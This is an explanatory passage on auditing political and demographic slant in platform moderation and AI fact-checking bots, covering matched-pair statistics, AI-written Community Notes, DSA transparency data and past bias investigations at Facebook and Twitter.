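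Comparing the bots with human fact-checkers on each party's posts would help, but 100 posts are too few to split by party. If 60 came from Republicans and 40 from Democrats, chance alone could easily make the two agreement rates differ by ten percentage points.

On the posts that both bots rated, they agreed in 52.6% of cases and strongly disagreed in 13.6%, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. An auditor could sort the strong disagreements by the party of the post's author. If Grok were the more lenient bot in 70% of the disagreements over Republicans' posts and 50% of those over Democrats' posts, the two bots would differ in how they treat the parties. The choice of posts could not easily explain this, since both bots judged the same ones. The auditor still wouldn't know which bot was slanted, and would miss any slant that the two share. Grok's verdicts also may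 not all come from the same system, since its operator changed its instructions during 2025.

Slanted verdicts from these bots could influence what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

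### How raters judge AI-written notes

Community Notes gives auditors a fuller record because X publishes failed notes as well as successful ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used this record to evaluate an AI note writer that they built and ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI writer searched for evidence with a Grok model and wrote with an OpenAI model, producing 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

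They divided the raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups by the viewpoint X's software had inferred for them. The table gives the average ratings implied by their statistical model, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

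Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage among right-leaning raters was tiny. One possible reason is that right-leaning raters have less trust in the outlets the AI cited. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human writers, who more often cited posts on X. Right-leaning raters may also have noticed a real slant in the notes, or disliked seeing posts from their own side corrected. Ratings measure whether people accept a note, not whether it is accurate, so they can't show which explanation is right.

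X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, even though the AI notes had better ratings. The main reason seems to be timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human writers often wrote their notes first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's software pulls a note's helpfulness score, the $i_n$ in the rating model, towards zero when the note has few ratings, so a late note can score lower than an equally good early one.

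To correct for this, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, and reran X's scoring code. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. They also compared ratings from people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest, which is a real but small advantage.

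The R Street Institute found a much larger advantage for AI notes. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X published 18.0% of them and 8.9% of human notes. R Street compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with all human notes, but human writers can choose any post, while AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same set of posts, though they tested only their own AI writer. The choice of comparison therefore heavily affects which kind of note looks more successful.

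When R Street's study ended, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still needed more ratings and so had no verdict. R Street therefore also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share X published out of the notes it either published or rejected. This rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

This rate leaves out too many notes for a slant audit. Only 6,391 of the AI notes, about a fifth, had received a verdict. Some of the others had too few ratings, but X had blocked many because their early ratings split sharply along political lines. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that were short of ratings, which leaves roughly 15,500 that this filter had stopped. Political slant would probably matter most in these notes.

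Notes on two parties' posts can also have the same success rate even when X publishes more notes on one party's posts. Suppose AI writers propose 1,000 notes on each party's posts, and X publishes 160 and rejects 40 for one party but publishes 80 and rejects 20 for the other. The success rate is 80% for both, but one party's posts carry twice as many notes. An auditor should report published, rejected and undecided notes separately for each party, and count notes that the filter blocked separately from those that few people rated.

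### The DSA Transparency Database

The largest public record of moderation decisions is the EU's DSA Transparency Database. When a platform removes or otherwise restricts a post in the EU, it must explain the decision to the user in a *statement of reasons*. Online platforms must also send each statement to the database, without personal data. The European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months and classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of these decisions have nothing to do with politics, since prohibited products and consumer information are among the most common categories.

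The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields of a statement. The ones most useful to a slant auditor are these:

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, demotion, label, account suspension or another measure |
| Ground | Illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms |
| Category | For example, illegal or harmful speech, or negative effects on civic discourse or elections |
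| Facts | A free-text account of up to 5,000 characters |
| Content | Its type, language and date |
| Source | What led to the decision, such as a notice from an officially recognised flagger |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |

The two automation fields cover detection and decision separately. If a classifier finds a post and a moderator decides to remove it, the platform should enter "yes" for detection and "not automated" for the decision.

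The database doesn't permit a direct test for slant. It does not contain the moderated content, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so an auditor can't judge whether a decision was right. It also doesn't identify the author or the author's party. A thousand removals in the elections category could all concern one party or be evenly divided between parties. And because the database covers only restrictions, it has no record of posts that platforms left alone.

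In the database, language comes closest to a group label. An auditor could count removals of posts in Hungarian and in German, but would also need to know how many posts people wrote in each language and how many broke the rules. The database may be more useful for showing which decisions to ask about in a request under Article 40(4). The auditor should save the files early, because the Commission withdraws them from public download after 18 months.

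Even the information platforms provide is often unreliable. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the June 2024 European elections to see whether the platforms had changed their moderation or improved their reporting.

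The researchers found no clear change in moderation around the elections, except that LinkedIn moderated an unusual number of comments for election misinformation on 11 September 2024. They could identify this because LinkedIn had used the specific category for elections. On average, the platforms put about 41% of their statements in a vague category called "scope of platform service", barely less than in the first 100 days. Four of them never filled in any of the optional fields. A platform could therefore have changed how it treated political posts without the database showing it.

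New EU rules that took effect on 1 July 2025 gave companies' own transparency reports a common format and aligned the database's categories with it, so outsiders can now compare the two more easily. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight platforms. It counts the actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. These counts should roughly match across the two sources.

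| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X sends the database only statements about illegal content. It marked nearly all of them as involving no automation, even though it reported acting on the same day that users created the content. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had noted the same contradiction at Meta before the format changed. An auditor therefore cannot use the database to compare Facebook's fully automated decisions with its human ones.

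Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is correct. The platforms may have made errors or interpreted the rules differently, so the mismatches do not prove that anyone concealed decisions. But the mismatches are large enough that an auditor should not rely on the database alone to measure the volume of moderation or the role of automation.

The companies' reports now also include error rates for automated moderation, which the largest platforms must break down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A higher error rate for one language could be a sign of slant against its speakers, but each company decides what counts as an error.

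Overall accuracy can be especially misleading. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for posts by users but a detection rate of only 0.15%. Both figures could be true if violations are rare. When ten posts in 1,000 break the rules, a system that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

### Repairing the selection

The most thorough fix is to have people judge a random sample of posts independently of the system. The auditor draws posts from both sides, including ones the system never reviewed, hides the authors' names and asks a balanced group of raters whether each post is false or breaks a rule. Comparing these judgements with the system's decisions gives its false-positive and false-negative rates.

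Suppose each side writes 100,000 posts, and the platform removes 2,000 from side A and 1,000 from side B. The raters find that 90% of the removed posts on each side broke the rules, as did 1% of the posts left up. These equal rates may make the platform seem even-handed, even though it caught 1,800 of A's 2,780 violations (65%) and only 900 of B's 1,890 (48%). It also wrongly removed A's acceptable posts about twice as often as B's.

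The 1% is hard to estimate precisely because a sample of 300 posts that the platform left up would contain only about three violations. If the raters found two, the estimate of A's detection rate would be 73%, and if they found four, it would be 58%. Raters can also infer an author's politics from some posts even when the name is hidden, and without context they can mistake a joke for a false claim. The auditor also needs the text of removed posts, which usually only the platform has.

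Comparing near-identical posts requires less data. People on both sides often share the same video or copy the same rumour word for word, which gives matched pairs. If the platform labels one side's copies more often, differences in content can't easily explain it. But the accounts may have different records of past violations, more users may have reported one copy, or some people may have shared the claim to mock it. Posts that appeal to both sides are also atypical, so the result may not apply to more partisan material.

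Many people ask a chatbot about the same post, so an auditor can compare its answers while keeping the post constant. Mantzarlis describes a public tracker that lists the posts with the most requests to Grok and the median reply to each. An auditor could check whether Grok gave Republican and Democratic askers different answers about the same post. The two groups might ask at different times or word their questions differently, so the auditor should compare similarly worded requests made within about an hour of each other.

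Successful appeals are useful evidence because the platform itself admits the mistake. But they show only the wrongful removals that somebody challenged, not the violations that the system missed. Dividing each side's reversals by the share of its removals that users appealed corrects for unequal appeal rates only if the appealed cases resemble the rest, and they probably don't, because users are likely to appeal their strongest cases. The platform can do better by reviewing a random sample of all removals, appealed or not, preferably with reviewers who can't see the original decision. But if the reviewers share the bias of the original decision, they will uphold the mistakes.

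Because posts can be deleted, the auditor has to check saved posts often, perhaps every few minutes at first and daily later. The timing of a disappearance and any notice the platform leaves can help show whether the platform removed the post or the author deleted it. The auditor has to check a chatbot's replies just as often, since a reply is hard to interpret once the post it judged has gone.

Frequent checks can be expensive, and keeping posts that people have deleted raises privacy problems. Frequent checks also miss posts that a filter blocks before publication. If the filter is harsher on one side, the auditor's collection will lack more of that side's posts.

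## Planning the sample and reading the result

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a fact-checking bot flags Republicans' claims as doubtful more often than Democrats'. The example and its results are invented, but a real audit would use the same arithmetic. The group plans to use matched pairs of claims, each with one Republican and one Democratic speaker.

Before sending any queries, the group writes down that it will measure the share of claims the bot calls false. It also decides that the smallest gap that matters is 3 percentage points. Fixing the measure in advance is standard advice, found for example in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten governments' AI bodies. An auditor who tries several wordings and reports only the most striking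 result can find slant almost anywhere. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research on data labelled by language models, in which someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

### Why small slants need large samples

A design without pairs is the easiest to start with. Suppose the bot flags 20% of Democrats' posts and 23% of Republicans', and the group checks 100 unrelated posts from each side. It should expect 20 and 23 flags, but the difference between the counts typically varies by about six from sample to sample, so the group couldn't distinguish a real difference of three from chance.

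The sample size depends on two choices. The *significance level* is how often the test will raise a false alarm when there is no slant, and *power* is how often it will detect a real gap of a given size. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the number of items needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two flag rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

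| Flag rates | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 23% | 2,940 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 |

With only 500 posts per side, the group would detect the 3-point gap about one time in five. If it then reported no significant difference, readers would learn very little about the bot.

### What matched pairs save

The group instead tests 1,000 matched pairs, asking the bot once about each version:

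| | Democratic version called false | Democratic version not called false |
|---|---|---|
| Republican version called false | 170 | 60 |
| Republican version not called false | 30 | 740 |

The flag rates are again 23% and 20%. But both speakers made the same claims, so differences between easy and hard claims cancel out, and only the 90 pairs with different verdicts affect the gap. If *b* pairs change against one side and *c* against the other, out of *n* pairs, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

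$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

That gives a gap of 3 points with a standard error of 0.94. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from roughly 1.1 to 4.9 points. With 1,000 unrelated posts per side and the same flag rates, the interval would have run from −0.6 to 6.6, so the group could not have ruled out a gap of zero.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could have produced the result. It excludes the 910 pairs in which both versions got the same verdict. If the speaker's party made no difference, each of the other 90 would be equally likely to go against either side. Ninety coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 only about twice in a thousand tries, so the *p-value*, the chance of such a split from a fair bot, is about 0.002. It should not be read as the chance that the bot is fair.

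Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They found that the "mid-p" version performs well, and it is particularly useful when few pairs differ. In this example, every common version gives about the same answer. For the earlier chatbot example, with 32 changes against Republicans and 16 against Democrats in 400 pairs, the p-value is about 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation there too, but the slant could be trivial or large.

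Pairing reduces the number of queries most when the verdict rarely changes within a pair. If 9% of pairs change, as here, the group needs about 780 pairs to detect a 3-point gap with 80% power, or 1,560 queries instead of 5,880. If 20% change, it needs about 1,740 pairs. A pilot with 100 or 200 pairs would give a rough estimate of the rate to plan for. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a similar case, in which comparing two models on the same questions takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

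The group also analyzes true and false claims separately. Among 800 true claims, 45 verdicts change against Republicans and 18 against Democrats, a gap of 3.4 points with an interval from 1.4 to 5.3. Among 200 false claims, 15 verdicts change against Republicans and 12 against Democrats, a gap of 1.5 points with an interval from −3.6 to 6.6. The bot seems to discredit true statements by Republicans more often. But the group can't say that the bot treats false statements evenly, because the interval includes gaps twice as large as the 3 points the group said would matter. The group could say so only if the whole interval were between −3 and 3.

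### Repeated answers and related claims

The group sends all the Republican versions a second time to see how often the bot changes its verdict between runs. Forty verdicts change, about half in each direction, so perhaps 40 of the 90 differences between the parties are also random. Random changes don't favour either side on average, but they widen the interval. If the group could remove them by repeating every question, it might be left with 40 changes against Republicans and 10 against Democrats. The gap would still be 3 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.4.

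Repeats are a good use of queries only when new pairs are hard to get. Asking about each version five times takes 10,000 queries. The group could instead use those queries to test 5,000 different pairs once each, which would narrow the interval to between 2.2 and 3.8. But people have to write and review the extra pairs, which may cost far more than the queries. In one of Miller's examples, with only 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

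The group must average the repeated answers to each claim before calculating the interval, because ten answers to one claim don't count as ten independent claims. It shouldn't lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier verdicts. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test.

Claims on the same topic aren't fully independent either. The group's 1,000 pairs cover 20 topics, with 50 pairs on each. If the bot is suspicious of Republicans on immigration, all 50 immigration pairs will tend to show it, and the group has learned less than 50 separate facts. A common correction multiplies the squared standard error by

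$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of pairs per topic and ρ measures how similar the gaps are within a topic. Even a ρ of 0.02 nearly doubles the squared standard error, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 505 independent ones. The interval widens to between 0.4 and 5.6 points, and the p-value rises from 0.002 to about 0.02. In real reading-comprehension tests with several questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error could be three times the uncorrected one.

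The group can draw whole topics at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the gap varies between draws, without having to guess ρ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for paraphrases, resampling whole questions along with all their rewordings. Twenty topics are rather few for this method. Spreading the 1,000 pairs over 100 topics would have given an interval from 1.0 to 5.0 at the same ρ, but left only ten pairs to study each topic.

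### Which claims, and who rates the answers

The choice of claims is often the largest source of error. Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%. But when Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions, random variation in the answers was usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions, because pairing had already removed much of the latter. Wang's pairs were models, not speakers, but an auditor using matched pairs of speakers should probably expect something similar and measure both kinds of variation.

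Neither calculation helps if the audit's claims don't reflect what users ask about. Suppose the bot has an 8-point slant on election claims and none on anything else. If 40% of users' questions are about elections but only 5% of the auditor's claims are, users face an average gap of 3.2 points and the audit will find about 0.4. Testing more claims from the same source will narrow the margin of error, but the estimate will stay near 0.4.

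*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions tested from its accuracy on all similar questions. The estimate of the second needs a wider uncertainty interval. Auditors who want to draw conclusions about political claims in general should sample at random from the claims users ask about, if they can get them. Several auditors can also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a scheme in which each auditor sends its own queries and shares only summary figures, which divides the work and covers more kinds of users.

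The bot answers in sentences, so somebody has to decide whether a reply means "false". If the group uses a language model for this, its choice of model can matter more than its choice of claims. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, disagreements involving the AI judges accounted for 73% of the uncertainty. When Messing compared chatbots' answers using a single judge and prompt, a larger sample didn't solve the problem, because it narrowed the intervals around that judge's ratings. At a sample of 2,000, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time.

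Using three judges and three prompts on the safety ratings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. The group settles on three judges and has people check a random sample of the replies, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for any automated scoring.

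### Twenty topics and a likely false alarm

The group may want to test each topic separately to find which ones cause the gap. If it tests 20 topics at the 5% level and the bot has no slant on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The group ranks the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is below that, the group compares the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported topics, which suits a first search for problems. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not only those the user chooses to report.

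On immigration, ten verdicts change and nine of them go against Republicans. Taken alone, that result has a p-value of 0.02, but it fails Holm's test, so the group treats it as a reason to run a new test on immigration with fresh claims. Even ten changes out of ten in the same direction would only just have passed. Fifty pairs per topic are too few to detect anything but a very large slant, so an auditor who cares about one topic should calculate a sample size for that topic.

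*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real audit of X's feed that had the same difficulty. The researchers ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts with 14 invented personalities and varied the age, gender or location that X could see. These changes had almost no effect when averaged over all the personalities, but within individual personalities the researchers found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. A joint test also showed that the effects differed between personalities, so X does seem to respond to these signals. But roughly half of the individual effects could be false alarms, and the researchers can't tell which ones from the count alone.

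### Saving queries

An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) start with a large pool of texts that already have correct labels and send a small, balanced sample to the system. They then train two small models that roughly reproduce the scores received so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those scores allow and the other with the smallest. The difference between these two gaps shows how much uncertainty remains. They next query the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeat the process until the gaps are close together.

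The researchers measured how much better a system ranks harmful above harmless comments for one group than for another. On a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately given a severe bias, their method needed 144 queries to estimate this gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. The advantage was smaller on GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations and had a much smaller gap between men and women. There, their method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. When the researchers accepted an error of 0.05 on this task, the counts were 148 and 212.

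The method also needs a lot of computing, and its intervals are not guaranteed when the small models work very differently from the audited one. It saves queries but not labels, because the auditor needs correct labels for the whole pool at the start. It is therefore most useful when a vendor charges high prices or limits access, and less useful to a group that spends most of its money on checking claims. Extra queries are still valuable. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that in simulated audits, more queries and computing improved estimates of a fairness gap more than deeper access to the model did.

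Another way to keep the sample small is to stop collecting data once the evidence is strong enough. An auditor can't do this by repeating an ordinary test as the data arrive, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing ten times at equal intervals, each at the 5% level, raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19%. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a sequential test that allows continuous checking.

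An auditor can check for slant after every pair by tracking the winnings of an imaginary sceptic, who starts with $1 and bets 30% of her current money on each pair. She wins if the verdict changes against Republicans, loses if it changes against Democrats and gets her stake back if it doesn't change. If the bot is fair, the bets are fair too, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a slant as soon as the sceptic has $20. If the changes had run steadily at two to one against Republicans, she would have reached $20 after 36 wins and 18 losses, or about 600 pairs instead of 1,000.

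This bet can detect only a slant against Republicans, so Chugg and colleagues use earlier results to adjust the size and direction of the stake. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test kept false alarms within the guaranteed limit, while repeated ordinary tests greatly exceeded it. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies sequential tests on several streams of data at once, which could suit an auditor who follows many languages. However, an audit that stops as soon as the evidence is convincing tends to overstate the gap. If the group wants a good estimate as well as an alarm, it should finish the planned sample.

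### What the report must state

Readers need enough detail to judge the result and, ideally, repeat the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to disclose their purpose, methods, the system's version and settings, confidence intervals, limitations and any conflicts of interest. The group's report might contain the following:

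| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | The bot's public website, 2–6 March 2026; the company publishes no version number |
| Settings | Web search on, a new conversation for each query, each version asked once |
| Claims | 1,000 pairs on 20 topics, with their source, the review procedure and the number of pairs rejected |
| Rating procedure | Majority of three AI judges, with their instructions; people checked 200 replies and agreed on 194 |
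| Result | 23% of Republican and 20% of Democratic versions called false; gap of 3.0 points, 95% interval 0.4 to 5.6 after allowing for topics |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, claims about the speaker's own record, users with a long history on the site |
| Company's reply | Printed in full, with the group's response |

The headline should give the interval that accounts for variation between topics, even though the simpler one looks more impressive. The report should also list every comparison the group made, including the 19 topics that raised no suspicion. The group should publish most of the pairs but keep some back for later tests, as ISED recommends, in case a developer trains on the public ones.

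ISED doesn't mention a reply from the company, but an audit that reports slant in a named product ought to include one. Before publication, the group should send the company its results and a good sample of the pairs, with a reasonable deadline for replying. The company may point out a faulty pair, in which case the group can drop it and recalculate. Or it may explain that it changed the bot on the third day of testing, which the group can check by comparing the results from before and after the change. If the company doesn't answer, the group should say so in the report and give the date it asked.

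## Judging past investigations of moderation bias

Few past investigations of moderation bias resemble the audit just described. Some investigators saw a company's internal data but couldn't publish it. Others had only the cases people chose to send them, though they were free to publish everything. Most of the best-known investigations also predate 2025, so they describe rules and software that platforms have since changed.

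### Two reviews that Facebook commissioned

In May 2018 Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and the law firm Covington & Burling to examine complaints that it was biased against conservatives. The team was free to choose whom to interview and what to conclude. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) drew on interviews with about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers.

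Interviewees complained about how Facebook ranked posts, its rules for posts and ads, how it enforced them, and the politics of its staff. Some said that Facebook had wrongly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. Many believed that it penalised conservative posts more often than liberal ones, but Kyl did not test this. The review contains no count of removals for either side, so it does not show whether Facebook treated conservatives differently.

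Critics on both sides objected. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called the review a smokescreen in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit* (2019) and asked Facebook to give a trusted third party access to its algorithm and key documents. MediaJustice, an advocacy group, complained that the review offered no evidence of actual bias.

One complaint did identify a rule that blocked one side's ads, and anyone could see this without a sample of removals. Facebook's ban on "sensational" ads never mentioned abortion, but it covered pictures of medical tubes attached to a human body, so Facebook had rejected anti-abortion ads about babies who survived premature birth. After the interviews, Facebook narrowed the ban to ads that show visible pain, distress, blood or bruising.

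Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led a separate civil rights audit of Facebook from 2018 to 2020. Her team's final report mentions interviews with more than 100 civil rights organisations. The auditors also dealt directly with the company and learned the results of some internal trials. In one six-month trial, moderators who specialised in a few kinds of violation made more accurate decisions and wrongly flagged fewer posts. Facebook also rewrote its guidance on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, because moderators had been removing too many such posts.

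The auditors most strongly criticized Facebook's written policies. Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking and presumed that their posts were newsworthy, so a post that broke the rules could stay up, even one calling for Muslims to be kept out of Congress. Facebook replied that it had used the newsworthiness exception for politicians only 15 times worldwide in the previous year, and once in the United States. Those figures don't include politicians' posts that moderators wrongly judged to be within the rules.

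Facebook also supplied the main figure on hate speech. By March 2020, its software, rather than a user, was first to identify 89% of the hate speech that the company removed, up from 65% a year earlier. But this percentage leaves out the hate speech that Facebook never removed. It also does not separate attacks on different groups, so it could not settle the complaint that Facebook protected Black, Jewish and Muslim users poorly.

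The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that Facebook did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Its chief operating officer wrote of the review's "profound effect" (Sandberg, 2020, *Making Progress on Civil Rights*), but the company kept the exemptions for politicians. Both reviews are now mainly of historical interest because Meta has since ended fact-checking in the United States and, in January 2025, loosened its rules on hate speech.

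### Dialect and toxicity scores

Academics found slant without any company's help by studying the labelled tweets that researchers use to train classifiers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) took two large collections of tweets labelled by paid annotators. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English or in English more typical of white users, then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of its training.

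Of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. For the second classifier, which looked for abusive tweets, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. The second classifier also passed as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

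These error rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, but the annotators contributed to the bias. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets from 0 to 1 on whether they could offend anyone. The average for tweets in African American English was 0.55. It fell to 0.44 when the researchers told workers the tweet's likely dialect or asked them to consider the author's likely race. If annotators had wrongly labelled harmless tweets as offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake would be counted as correct, so the true false positive rates could be even higher.

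Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps with five collections, including one that two of them had helped to create. The classifier trained on that collection labelled 17% of tweets in black-aligned language offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in white-aligned language. Nobody had labelled these test tweets by hand, so different base rates could explain part of the gap. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared tweets containing the same keyword. The gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear.

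Both teams mainly tested classifiers they had built themselves, so their figures do not describe any platform's decisions. Sap and colleagues also tried a few phrases on the Perspective API. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave an African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%. The example is vivid, but the researchers picked it by hand.

Bias against African American English persisted after the problem was publicized. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and several open tools on YouTube comments, tweets and transcribed interviews, and found this bias in most of them.

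In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current *guard models*, which are language models trained to screen text. They checked whether each system could tell harmful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones as well as an individual native speaker could. The systems fell short of that standard in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

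Sabadin and colleagues also found that if an auditor reports only false positives, the language a system is worst at interpreting can look the most fairly treated. A system that rarely flags anything in a language produces few false positives in it but also gives that language's speakers little protection. The researchers did not test any commercial service, so their result for Arabic does not measure Meta's or any other company's product.

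### Removals that users reported

A survey can reach people whose removed posts no longer appear anywhere. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 American social media users whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported this more often than others.

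The researchers then analysed longer answers from 207 people in these groups. The posts that conservatives described often contained misinformation, hate speech or material that someone found offensive. Platforms had often removed transgender users' posts as adult content even though the posts followed the rules, and many of the posts that Black users lost were about racism. Haimson and colleagues concluded that platforms had often applied their rules correctly to conservatives, whereas many removals in the other two groups were mistakes or unclear cases.

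The survey is good evidence that all three groups felt wronged, but weaker evidence about how the platforms treated them. It counted only removals that people disputed. If platforms removed posts from 20% of each of two groups, and three-quarters of those people objected in one group but half in the other, the survey would show rates of 15% and 10%. The researchers also judged the posts from users' descriptions, without seeing the platforms' records. They disclose that they are all politically liberal, and a politically balanced panel would have made their contrast between the groups more convincing. Users blamed volunteer moderators, not the company, for about 23% of the removals.

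Haimson and colleagues also recount press reports of an internal investigation with much better data. In 2019, Facebook researchers found that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. The researchers were in a position to find out whether this disparity came from slant, but their managers stopped the research. The company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

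### Twitter's study of its own ranking

Twitter's researchers had a randomised experiment, which no outsider had. Since 2016 the company had kept a random group of users on a feed that showed the newest tweets first. In 2021 the researchers compared the reach of politicians' tweets in that group with their reach among users whose feed an algorithm ranked. An amplification of 100% means ranking doubled a tweet's reach.

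In Canada, Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified tweets by Liberal politicians by 43% and those by Conservatives by 167%, according to The Conversation. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The differences were significant for parties as groups but not for individual politicians. The researchers also found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning news among 6.2 million articles shared in the United States.

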